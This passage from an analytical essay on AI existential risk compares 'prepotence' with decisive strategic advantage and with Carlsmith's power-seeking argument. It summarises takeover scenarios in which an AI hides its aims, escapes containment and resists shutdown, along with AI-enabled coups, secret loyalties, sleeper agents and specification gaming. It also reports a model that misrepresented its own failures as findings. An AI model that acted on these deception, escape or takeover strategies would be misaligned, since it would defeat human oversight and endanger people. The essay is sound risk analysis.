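where *s* ranges over the prepotent systems that someone might deploy. (The notation is again a gloss.) Human fragility is a reason to think that *P*(extinction | *s*) is high for most conceivable systems. It gives no information about *P*(*s*), the chance that people will deploy a given system.

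Their conclusion therefore applies only to an AI that nobody has tried to make safe, which would describe few deliberate projects by serious developers. They expect more and better coordinated effort to reduce the risk, but say it is hard to tell by how much without "a rigorous theory of global human safety". They suggest it might be enough if AI researchers as a whole became deeply engaged in the problem, and they leave open whether less care would be enough.

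Selection by people protects them only if they select for the right property and can observe it. Builders can learn which property matters by trial and error, but AI developers could not learn it from a prepotent AI that killed them. Buyers may also select for a different property. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, includes a story in which companies adopt management software because it is profitable, and the resulting automated industries eventually deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

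An AI with goals might also choose to spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts much of the fragility argument. If misaligned AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that might go as far as boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough.

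The notes estimate that a takeover by misaligned AIs would carry about a 25% chance of literal human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people then alive. About 15 of those 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, and the rest come from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people.

These figures depend on the notes' guess of perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The AIs might care a little about people themselves, or someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. A commenter who found the reasoning sensible could not put the chance above 10–15%, which would make extinction the most likely result. The notes include a warning that they are "pretty low-effort" and that the topic is very speculative, so the general point about what the AIs would give up to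 keep people alive is more useful than the percentages.

The fragility argument has a gap. An AI could make the open air lethal everywhere and still keep people alive in shelters, as machines already do for astronauts. Humanity would then survive even though nearly all of the Earth was uninhabitable.

However, the gap exists only for some kinds of AI. A self-copying program with no goals has not even a slight preference for human survival. Redwood Research also makes an exception for AIs that compete in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, if sparing people would take a substantial share of any one AI's resources. The fragility argument is therefore strongest for systems that do not behave like a single rational agent, which are the ones Critch and Krueger most wanted to include.

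Critch later became willing to give a number, and *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points come from losing control of one of the first highly general systems. The other 50 come from gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI, with extinction following through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. This personal forecast is far more pessimistic than Redwood Research's 25%, even though Redwood's figure assumes an AI takeover and Critch's does not. Critch's pessimism is partly about who ends up controlling AI, since some of these people may not mind if it replaces humanity.

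### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Whether a serious effort could make prepotent AI safe depends partly on how well organisations can manage dangerous technology. Critch and Krueger contrast two bodies of research on this. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophic failures are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways its operators did not foresee, and tight coupling means that each failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. If AI turned the whole world into such a system, Perrow's theory would imply that people should expect catastrophe by default. Research on highly reliable organisations, however, suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident.

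Recent writing about AI draws on both traditions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Normalization of deviance occurs when people come to accept departures from safe practice because nothing terrible has happened yet. The paper identifies organisational patterns common to the three disasters, applies them to AI development, and concludes that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. Since all three cases ended in disaster, they cannot show how often organisations with the same patterns avoid one.

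*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is more hopeful, and argues that extreme rigour can prevent disasters. It draws on Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's work on reliable organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, whose habits include a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify and a commitment to resilience. It proposes similar norms for AI research, including public audits and exercises in which outsiders try to find flaws.

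Critch and Krueger's standard is safety over the indefinite future, and even a very good record over decades would be weak evidence of that. A system with a 1% chance of fatal failure each year has about a 74% chance of running for 30 years without one, about a 37% chance of lasting 100 years, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Reliable organisations also learn from small accidents, and their operators can usually halt work when something looks wrong, but people could not halt the transformation caused by a prepotent AI. Critch and Krueger call trying to build one an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, since AI can be highly beneficial without being prepotent.

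### Physical routes to extinction

The fragility argument also assumes that an AI could really push the Earth beyond what people can survive. The most detailed test of a related question is a 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. It then examined three possible means:

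- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world.
- Engineered pathogens were a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles, but industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable.

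The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. An AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

These findings partly support the fragility argument by showing that nobody could survive certain states of the Earth, and that industry on a realistic scale could produce at least one of them. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, provides some support from natural history, as some past cataclysms might wipe out humanity if they happened now.

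But RAND's work also shows that the human species is less fragile than the list of bodily needs suggests, because a few thousand survivors could be enough to rebuild the population. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a case for extinction has to explain more than extreme harm, since people live in many places and circumstances and some may adapt. In the calculation with 20 conditions, a condition should therefore count as broken only if it fails everywhere people could take refuge, which makes 5% a more demanding assumption than it first appears.

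Vermeer's remark about accidents is the most direct challenge to the fragility argument, which is mainly about unintended side effects. But RAND considered a world in which people could still notice the danger and respond, so its hypothetical AI has to hide its actions and evade international monitoring. A prepotent AI would not need secrecy, since people could not stop it even if they knew what it was doing. An unstoppable industry that did not need a mild climate might release powerful greenhouse gases as waste for decades. RAND's finding is good evidence that AI is unlikely to cause extinction by accident while people can still intervene, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once they no longer can.

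The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an AI need not kill everyone to take control, and that once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. To illustrate the first point, it cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender.

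The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination. The Netherlands was free again five years later, so the example does not show that conquest is permanent or that it leads to extinction. The Observatory also says that extinction would follow "if desired", which leaves the AI's motives undecided. One commenter complained that the reply described no concrete method that RAND had missed.

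The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the one Critch and Krueger state, namely that lethal states of the Earth exist and a sufficiently powerful industry could reach some of them. None of these studies shows that most of the states a prepotent AI would produce are lethal.

### Five ways a fatal AI could enter use

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The article adds that some recent AI agents have acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble what people fear.

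If a system did become capable of it, people could still make the mistake of deploying it for several reasons. Critch and Krueger classify these with a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers, so that every deployment of a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) falls under exactly one type. Critch and Russell later used the same method for a wider range of harms, with six types that depend on who is accountable and whether they meant to cause harm. The five types in ARCHES are:

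- Uncoordinated development: no single team is primarily responsible for the MPAI, so there may have been no joint effort to make it safe.
- Unrecognised prepotence: one team is responsible but does not realise in time that the technology is, or will become, unstoppable.
- Unrecognised misalignment: the team knows or suspects that the technology is prepotent, but wrongly believes that humanity can survive it.
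- Involuntary deployment: the team understands the danger, but the MPAI enters use without its permission, for example through an accident, a theft or the system's own actions.
- Voluntary deployment: the team knowingly allows the MPAI into use, whether out of indifference to human survival, out of malice, or because a confused moral argument has persuaded it.

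## First case: one AI takes power

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, a single AI becomes better at research than all human experts, hides its aims, gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to take over the world. This AI would normally also be prepotent, so the story is useful for comparing prepotence with decisive strategic advantage. The two concepts apply to the AI for different reasons, and with fairly small changes to the story, only one of them would apply.

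### Two versions of the takeover

Bostrom set out the original version in *Superintelligence*, in four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design but still depends on human programmers for most of the work.
2. The AI becomes better than the programmers at designing AI, and each improvement helps it make the next. By the end of this phase it also has superhuman skill in strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production.
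3. The AI prepares in secret. It conceals its abilities and aims, and cooperates for as long as people could still stop it. If its developers have cut it off from the internet, it may persuade them to connect it or hack its way out.
4. The AI is strong enough to act openly. It might kill everyone in a sudden strike, or simply begin construction on such a scale that it destroys the human habitat.

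The second ending in phase four is the one the human fragility argument predicts, since people die there as a side effect.

In this scenario, the AI has aims its developers did not intend. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, examines two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, an AI satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what the designers wanted. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. In goal misgeneralization, an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one perfectly during training but diverges from it after deployment.

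In a 2023 review, Hadshar found strong evidence that specification gaming happens, but no catastrophic case of it, and much thinner evidence for goal misgeneralization. One experiment in the review is relevant to takeover because more capable agents, when given a badly specified goal, departed further from what the researchers intended than less capable agents did, sometimes very suddenly. Hadshar also reported no public example of an AI seeking power for misaligned ends. Axios has since reported on AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously.

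*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives a more detailed version of the story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. One of them, Agent-4, surpasses the company's human researchers and sets out to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Employees find evidence of this, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using the model.

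In the one of the scenario's two endings that leads to takeover, the committee carries on because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The successor, Agent-5, becomes a trusted adviser to the company and the government, and people let it direct a huge expansion of robot factories. It then makes a secret deal with the leading Chinese AI, which both governments mistake for a peace agreement. The system that results from this deal kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

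Bostrom's AI gets most of its power through its own ingenuity, while people give Agent-5 most of what it needs. This makes the later Agent-5 scenario easier to believe for anyone who doubts that an AI could invent decisive weapons in secret, but it also gives people many more chances to refuse.

### When each concept begins to apply

An AI in such a story may gain a decisive strategic advantage before it becomes prepotent. Suppose it is in use but runs in a single data centre, and its plan will succeed if nobody suspects anything. It arguably already has this advantage, because secrecy is one of the things that would let it win.

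While the AI is still hiding its plan, it is probably not prepotent. The test in ARCHES assumes only that people suddenly agree to stop the AI, but they would have to know about it to agree. The test therefore removes the AI's secrecy, and people who knew about the plan could cut the power to the building. The AI becomes prepotent only when it could survive discovery, perhaps because it has copies in many countries or controls well-defended factories. In Bostrom's scenario, it reaches that point near the end of phase three, which is also why it can then stop hiding.

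A developer who waited until an AI was prepotent before acting would be too late, because people could no longer stop the AI even if they discovered it.

### Comparing the two concepts

Critch and Krueger compare prepotence with superintelligence and transformative AI when they define it, but not with a decisive strategic advantage. The answers in the table follow from the two definitions.

| Question | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotence |
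|---|---|---|
| What has the property? | An actor, such as a project, a state or an AI | An AI system or technology |
| Who is on the other side? | All the actor's rivals, human or machine | Everyone alive, acting together |
| Must anything happen? | No, the holder may never use it | Yes, deployment would transform the Earth |
| Does it require aims? | The holder must be able to pursue domination | No |
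| Can several have it at once? | Normally not | Yes |
| What would end it? | A rival catches up or finds a defence | People become able to stop or reverse the change |

An AI could hold a decisive strategic advantage, but so could a small group of people with an obedient AI. Prepotence is by definition a property of technology.

The second row matters because an actor can dominate opponents who would beat it if they all worked together. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with several hundred Spaniards and a far larger army of indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. An AI might likewise promise each government an advantage over its neighbours and defeat them one at a time. An AI that could reliably do this would have a decisive strategic advantage, but it would not be prepotent if a united humanity could still defeat it. Prepotence is more demanding in this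 respect because humanity must be unable to stop the AI even by working together.

In other respects, prepotence requires less. An AI can start a process that nobody can stop without being able to govern anything or defend itself against every enemy. An automated industry that could never conquer a country might still change the atmosphere irreversibly. The industry would not need a single owner or an overall plan.

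Bostrom thought an AI less likely than a human government to leave a decisive strategic advantage unused. Most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and governments are similarly cautious, but an AI might value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Human conspirators also have to worry that their colleagues will betray them, whereas an AI's copies might all share the same goals. These are reasons to expect that the advantage would lead to domination, but they depend on the AI's goals, which the definition of a decisive strategic advantage does not cover.

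The claim that only one actor can have the advantage at a time has an exception. Suppose that two AIs are equally strong and whichever attacks first is certain to win. Each could take over the world by attacking first, so both seem able to achieve world domination, even though neither is ahead. It is simpler to reserve the word "advantage" for an actor that is ahead and to treat this case as a dangerous standoff.

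The two properties can also end separately. If a competitor catches up with an AI that has already taken over most of the world's industry, the AI loses its decisive strategic advantage, but people are no better able to stop it than before. Engineers might also discover a way to shut the AI down that would work only if every country took part. The discovery itself would end the AI's prepotence, but if the countries could not agree to use it, the AI could still dominate them all.

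### An AI that could dominate but never does

Suppose an AI designs medicines for the company that owns it. It is skilled enough at hacking and persuasion that any attempt it made to take over the world would succeed, but it has a completely stable disposition never to try. The AI has a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense that the United States may have had one in 1945.

The AI that designs medicines is not prepotent. If its medicines have only a moderate effect on the world, it is not transformative. If they transform human life, it is still not unstoppable, because the company or its customers can stop asking for new ones. This would be true even if nobody could destroy the AI against its will, since the definition concerns the AI's impact, not its survival.

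In practice, nobody would know that the disposition was stable. A retraining run, a fault or an unusual request might change it, and a deployed technology would then become prepotent. Bostrom's concept is a more cautious basis for warnings here because it depends on what the AI could do, while the definition of prepotence requires predicting what the AI would do.

Critch and Krueger do not explain how to apply "would transform" when the outcome is uncertain. If the AI has a 10% chance of ever using its power, it is natural to say it has a 10% chance of being prepotent. That chance is more than enough to make deploying it reckless, but a regulator who asked only whether the AI was more likely than not to be prepotent would approve it.

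### Two rival AIs that check each other

Suppose that two AIs, North and South, each control half of the world's automated industry and weapons. Neither could defeat the other, so neither has a decisive strategic advantage. Both keep building mines, power stations and factories, and people cannot stop either AI.

Each AI is prepotent if the construction is extensive enough. People could not stop North by getting South to attack it, even if South obeyed them, because the two are evenly matched. The pair is also prepotent when viewed as one system, which the broad definition of an AI system allows.

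The example depends on North and South preventing each other from conquering but not from building. If every new factory gave the other side a reason to bomb it, perhaps neither AI would ever transform the Earth on the scale the definition requires. The war itself might transform it that much, in which case the two AIs would be prepotent together, though neither was alone.

If North and South later made a bargain, they could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because together they could dominate everyone else. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*. An observer who watched only for an actor capable of world domination would raise the alarm when the two AIs made their bargain, after people had already lost the ability to stop them. Bostrom's term is not meant for identifying multipolar outcomes like this one, and it would help even less in an economy of AI-run companies that nobody directs,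 where there may be no actor to assess.

Neither concept implies the other, because the AI that designs medicines has a decisive strategic advantage but is not prepotent, and North and South are prepotent but do not have a decisive strategic advantage.

### Carlsmith's power-seeking systems

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed a formulation that falls between the two concepts. It covers systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or political strategy, they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

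The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each a rough probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

1. Such systems will be possible and affordable to build (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
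4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, "in aggregate", until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The figures are subjective and, as Carlsmith writes, "highly-unstable", so they are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. The step from premise four to premise five is the most relevant here. Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not contain even a trillion-dollar failure.

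The words "in aggregate" distinguish this formulation from Bostrom's. If a thousand AI systems each take control of a thousandth of the world's resources, none can dominate the others, but people are left with nothing. Carlsmith says the argument focuses less than some others on one actor coming to dominate the world, and does not consider a concentrated takeoff essential to it. As with prepotence, the important relationship is between AI and humanity, and the AIs may be rivals.

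In another respect, Carlsmith's formulation is closer to Bostrom's, because its systems have objectives and plan how to achieve them. Carlsmith contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Power-seeking agents would actively resist containment. Critch and Krueger would also include passive damage, as long as an AI caused it, the change was large enough and nobody could stop it. In the pathogen example, where an AI releases a fatal disease and deletes itself, no system needs to seek power.

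The outcomes also differ, since Carlsmith's fifth premise requires people to lose their power permanently, while prepotence requires a transformation of the Earth. AI systems that took over every government but changed little else would satisfy Carlsmith's premise, but would be prepotent only if the change of rulers counted as a large enough impact. Conversely, a prepotent AI might leave people with considerable influence over their own affairs.

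Hadshar restates Carlsmith's argument in four steps and treats misaligned power-seeking as one kind of loss of control. A footnote lists work by Critch and Krueger under a separate heading, risks from interactions among many agents. That heading fits the emphasis of ARCHES well, but the two categories overlap. Carlsmith's fifth premise allows for many systems, and prepotence covers both a single AI that seizes power and many AIs.

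### Technological autonomy

All of these accounts need to explain how an AI could get so far ahead. Bostrom relies mainly on a system becoming better than people at improving AI. Critch and Krueger use the broader idea of technological autonomy, the ability to out-research the world's top experts combined. This is much harder than beating each expert separately in their own field.

Critch and Krueger describe two ways such an AI could lead to prepotence. It might build other systems that are prepotent, if the process that sets its priorities directed it to. Or it might become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific work in the physical world until people could no longer contend with it. Neither requires the AI to plan a takeover. An AI that pursued research for its own sake could become prepotent in the second way without any interest in ruling people.

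Superior intelligence does not guarantee this kind of power. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Research also requires laboratories, materials and time to run experiments. An AI with better ideas than any scientist could still fall short of technological autonomy if people owned all the equipment and would not let it use any.

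### How close AI was in late 2026

The best evidence about technological autonomy comes from AI research, where companies can measure how much their own models help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team looked at performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

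METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

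These figures allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's crossover point, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. If progress is now *r* times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's share of all current progress is 0.8(*r* − 1)/*r*, which is 40% for *r* = 2. METR would not have been surprised by an *r* as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would make the share about 18% or 53%. The calculation leaves out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. On these assumptions, Anthropic was approaching the crossover point and may have reached it.

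However, AI could greatly speed up research without being able to do it alone. If AI did a fraction *f* of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. AI would only have to do half the work to double the speed. Even if it did 95% of the work and the project went 20 times as fast, the project would still stop when the people stopped working.

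Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that a single jump in ability could explain the published models alone, but that the unreleased ones make a continuing acceleration much more plausible. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Mowshowitz considers the pace several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

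In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had by then crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The following month the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems were helping researchers design, tune and debug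 their successors, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own.

Both statements can be true if AI sped up some stages of the work while other stages still limited the overall pace. They may also differ in emphasis because one comes from a safety report and the other from a newspaper interview. Either way, people were still part of the process at both companies.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Graders applied the same standards they use for employees, and a task counted as automated only if the output met every requirement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it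 set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

In November the group tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for employees. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had found the models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. The tests covered a small set of tasks from one organisation, but the employee standard is far below technological autonomy, which would require a system to outdo all the world's leading experts combined.

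Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much the same weakness. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it remained much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. That gap may be closing, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

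AI research was moving towards technological autonomy in late 2026, though no AI had reached it. That progress does not necessarily bring any one company closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose one company leads another by an amount of progress that used to take six months. If AI doubles the speed of both, the lead shrinks to three months, because the follower can cover the same distance in half the time. If AI doubles only the leader's speed, then after a year the lead has grown to 18 months of progress at the old rate. A decisive strategic advantage requires something like the second situation.

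The first situation seems at least as likely. The two models at the top of Epoch's index in November came from different companies, and Critch and Krueger expected something like this. Their multiplicity thesis is that once a powerful AI can do useful work for one person or institution, others will have strong incentives to copy it, buy it or demand a share in controlling it. That would make it harder for any one AI to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, but people would still find them just as hard to stop, because all of them would be gaining on humanity at the same rate.

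## Second case: a few people take power with an obedient AI

A president, a general or the head of a company could use an AI to dominate everyone else, even if the AI had no aims of its own and did exactly what that person said. The person would then have a decisive strategic advantage, but the AI might not be prepotent, because someone could still tell it to stop.

### How a small group could seize a country

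In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how this might begin. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI would be much more capable than the systems of early 2025. The people best placed to misuse it would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

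More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. But even a small coup needs soldiers who will take part and other units that won't intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI could remove this protection in three ways.

First, rulers could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone. Even a dictator currently depends on people who can refuse an order, go on strike or warn the public. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders.

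Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties. A chief executive with a fully obedient AI workforce could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually some of the loyal models would be running military equipment. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. This shows that a model can hide a goal, but not that a hidden loyalty would survive many rounds of redesign or a determined audit.

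Third, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable models. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. A copy that also thought ten times as fast as a person would do as much thinking in one day as a person does in 30 eight-hour workdays. A group with this workforce could design weapons, hack into the army's robots or find legal ways to dismantle the checks on its power.

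These estimates are very rough. A coup also takes physical force. The fastest route Forethought describes is a secret build-up of weapons, which depends on robots that can run factories without human workers who might report it.

### From one country to the world

A coup gives its leaders control of one country, but a decisive strategic advantage requires the ability to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress might make one country far stronger than all the others. Whoever seized that country, which in 2025 would have been the United States, could then control the rest.

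Whether this happens depends on the size of the country's lead. If another nuclear power were only a few months behind, the coup would produce a dictator with a dangerous rival. Forethought recommends supporting advanced AI development in several countries and avoiding a single national project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. These recommendations would help keep such rivals in existence. A single project could reduce racing and improve security against theft, but outsiders would find it very hard to check its models for secret loyalties.

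Suppose a council of ten people does get far enough ahead. Its AI runs the army, the police and most of the economy in every country, and is rebuilding the world's industry to the council's design. The AI stops at once if any council member tells it to.

### Why the council's AI is not prepotent

Everyone outside the council is helpless. Strikes have no effect because AI does the work, and there are no human soldiers left to mutiny. But under the ARCHES definition, an AI is prepotent only if no existing group of humans could stop the transformation. The council could stop it, so this AI is not prepotent. Nor is it prepotent if we assume unanimous agreement, because if every living person suddenly wanted the transformation to stop, the council's ten members would too, and one of them would give the order. Assuming unanimity therefore leaves out the council's determination to stay in power,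 which is the main thing keeping everyone else under its control.

One could adapt the definition to describe the position of everyone outside the council. The second condition covers every group *G* of living people. If it covered only groups with no council members, the AI would be prepotent relative to the rest of humanity. Critch and Krueger do not propose this, but they describe prepotence as "relative to humanity", and a smaller group could easily replace "humanity" in that phrase. The first condition would still exclude ordinary weapons and local oppression, because it requires a change as large as everything humanity has done to the Earth.

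The adapted definition would also apply to an elected government that had sole control of such an AI, because it measures how powerless people are, regardless of whether those in charge have any right to their position. Using the definition requires specifying which group to leave out. That could be difficult if the AI had a secret loyalty, because outsiders would not know whom it served.

### Is this a fault in the definition?

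ARCHES is about human extinction, so it does not cover bad futures that people survive. Critch and Krueger also leave out new weapons and other hazardous technologies that AI might help people develop.

The focus on extinction explains why the council's AI is not a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), but not why it isn't prepotent at all, since a prepotent AI can be harmless or even beneficial. The better explanation is that prepotence is meant to identify when humanity as a whole has lost the ability to intervene. Under the council, one human decision could still end the transformation, for example if a member felt remorse or quarreled with the other nine. Critch and Krueger expect such quarrels because the creators of a powerful system may have worked as a united team without ever agreeing on how to use it.

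This limitation is reasonable given the concept's purpose. But it would be a serious flaw if a regulator used prepotence as its only test for dangerous AI, because the test would not flag a robot army that a dictator could reliably switch off.

ARCHES comes closest to the council case when it discusses voluntary deployment. It gives the example of a military or terrorist organisation that develops an MPAI "with the misguided hope of controlling it" to threaten its adversaries. This example fits the classification only because the organisation fails to control the AI. If it kept control and people survived, the AI would not be an MPAI.

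Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off switch under human control, hard-coded so that it works even if the AI's neural network behaves unexpectedly. A working switch prevents prepotence as long as someone can use it, but it can prevent a coup only if that person is independent of the rulers.

### If the council can no longer stop the AI

The council's AI would become prepotent if it stopped obeying and nobody had another way to halt what it was doing. Critch and Krueger distinguish instruction, the ability to tell an AI system what to do, from control, the ability to keep or regain command when instructions fail, for example by dismantling the system. The council needs only instruction until the AI refuses an order to stop. It would then need control, which it may have given up when it replaced the soldiers and engineers who could have attacked the data centres.

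A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* makes a similar argument. People who attempt a coup with AI have to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control it, so the commenter thinks the attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The commenter also acknowledges that if an AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who had asked for it, this would be some evidence that alignment was working.

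That evidence would be weak if the AI had a reason to wait. Forethought warns that people who staged a coup with deceptively misaligned systems might hold power only until those systems took it themselves. The council could test its AI by ordering it to pause for an hour, but an AI that obeyed this order might still refuse to shut down for good. The AI might be prepotent for years before the council found out.

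In an intermediate case, the AI follows every order except an order to end its industrial expansion. The council can decide where the factories go and who benefits from them, but the AI is still prepotent, because redirecting a transformation does not count as stopping it. The council also still dominates everyone else, so people can rule the world through an AI they cannot stop.

### If the change continues without the AI

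An AI that always obeyed could also become prepotent if the council told it to start something like the unstoppable disease in the pathogen example. Switching the AI off would not help once the change no longer depended on it.

Political changes, however, even permanent ones, would not make the AI prepotent as long as the council could end its own rule by ordering the AI to stand down. This would be true even if, after 50 years of the council's rule, nobody was left who knew how to run a parliament or a free press, and the old institutions never returned.

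### If the AI enforces the council's rule after its death

The council might order its AI to enforce its laws forever. ARCHES considers only what living people could do, so the council would no longer count as able to cancel the order once its last member died. If nobody else could cancel the order or defeat the AI, and the transformation was large enough, the AI would then be prepotent. It would become prepotent earlier if the council made the order irrevocable while its members were still alive. If the council instead let future generations change the system by voting, living people could still stop the AI, so it would not be prepotent.

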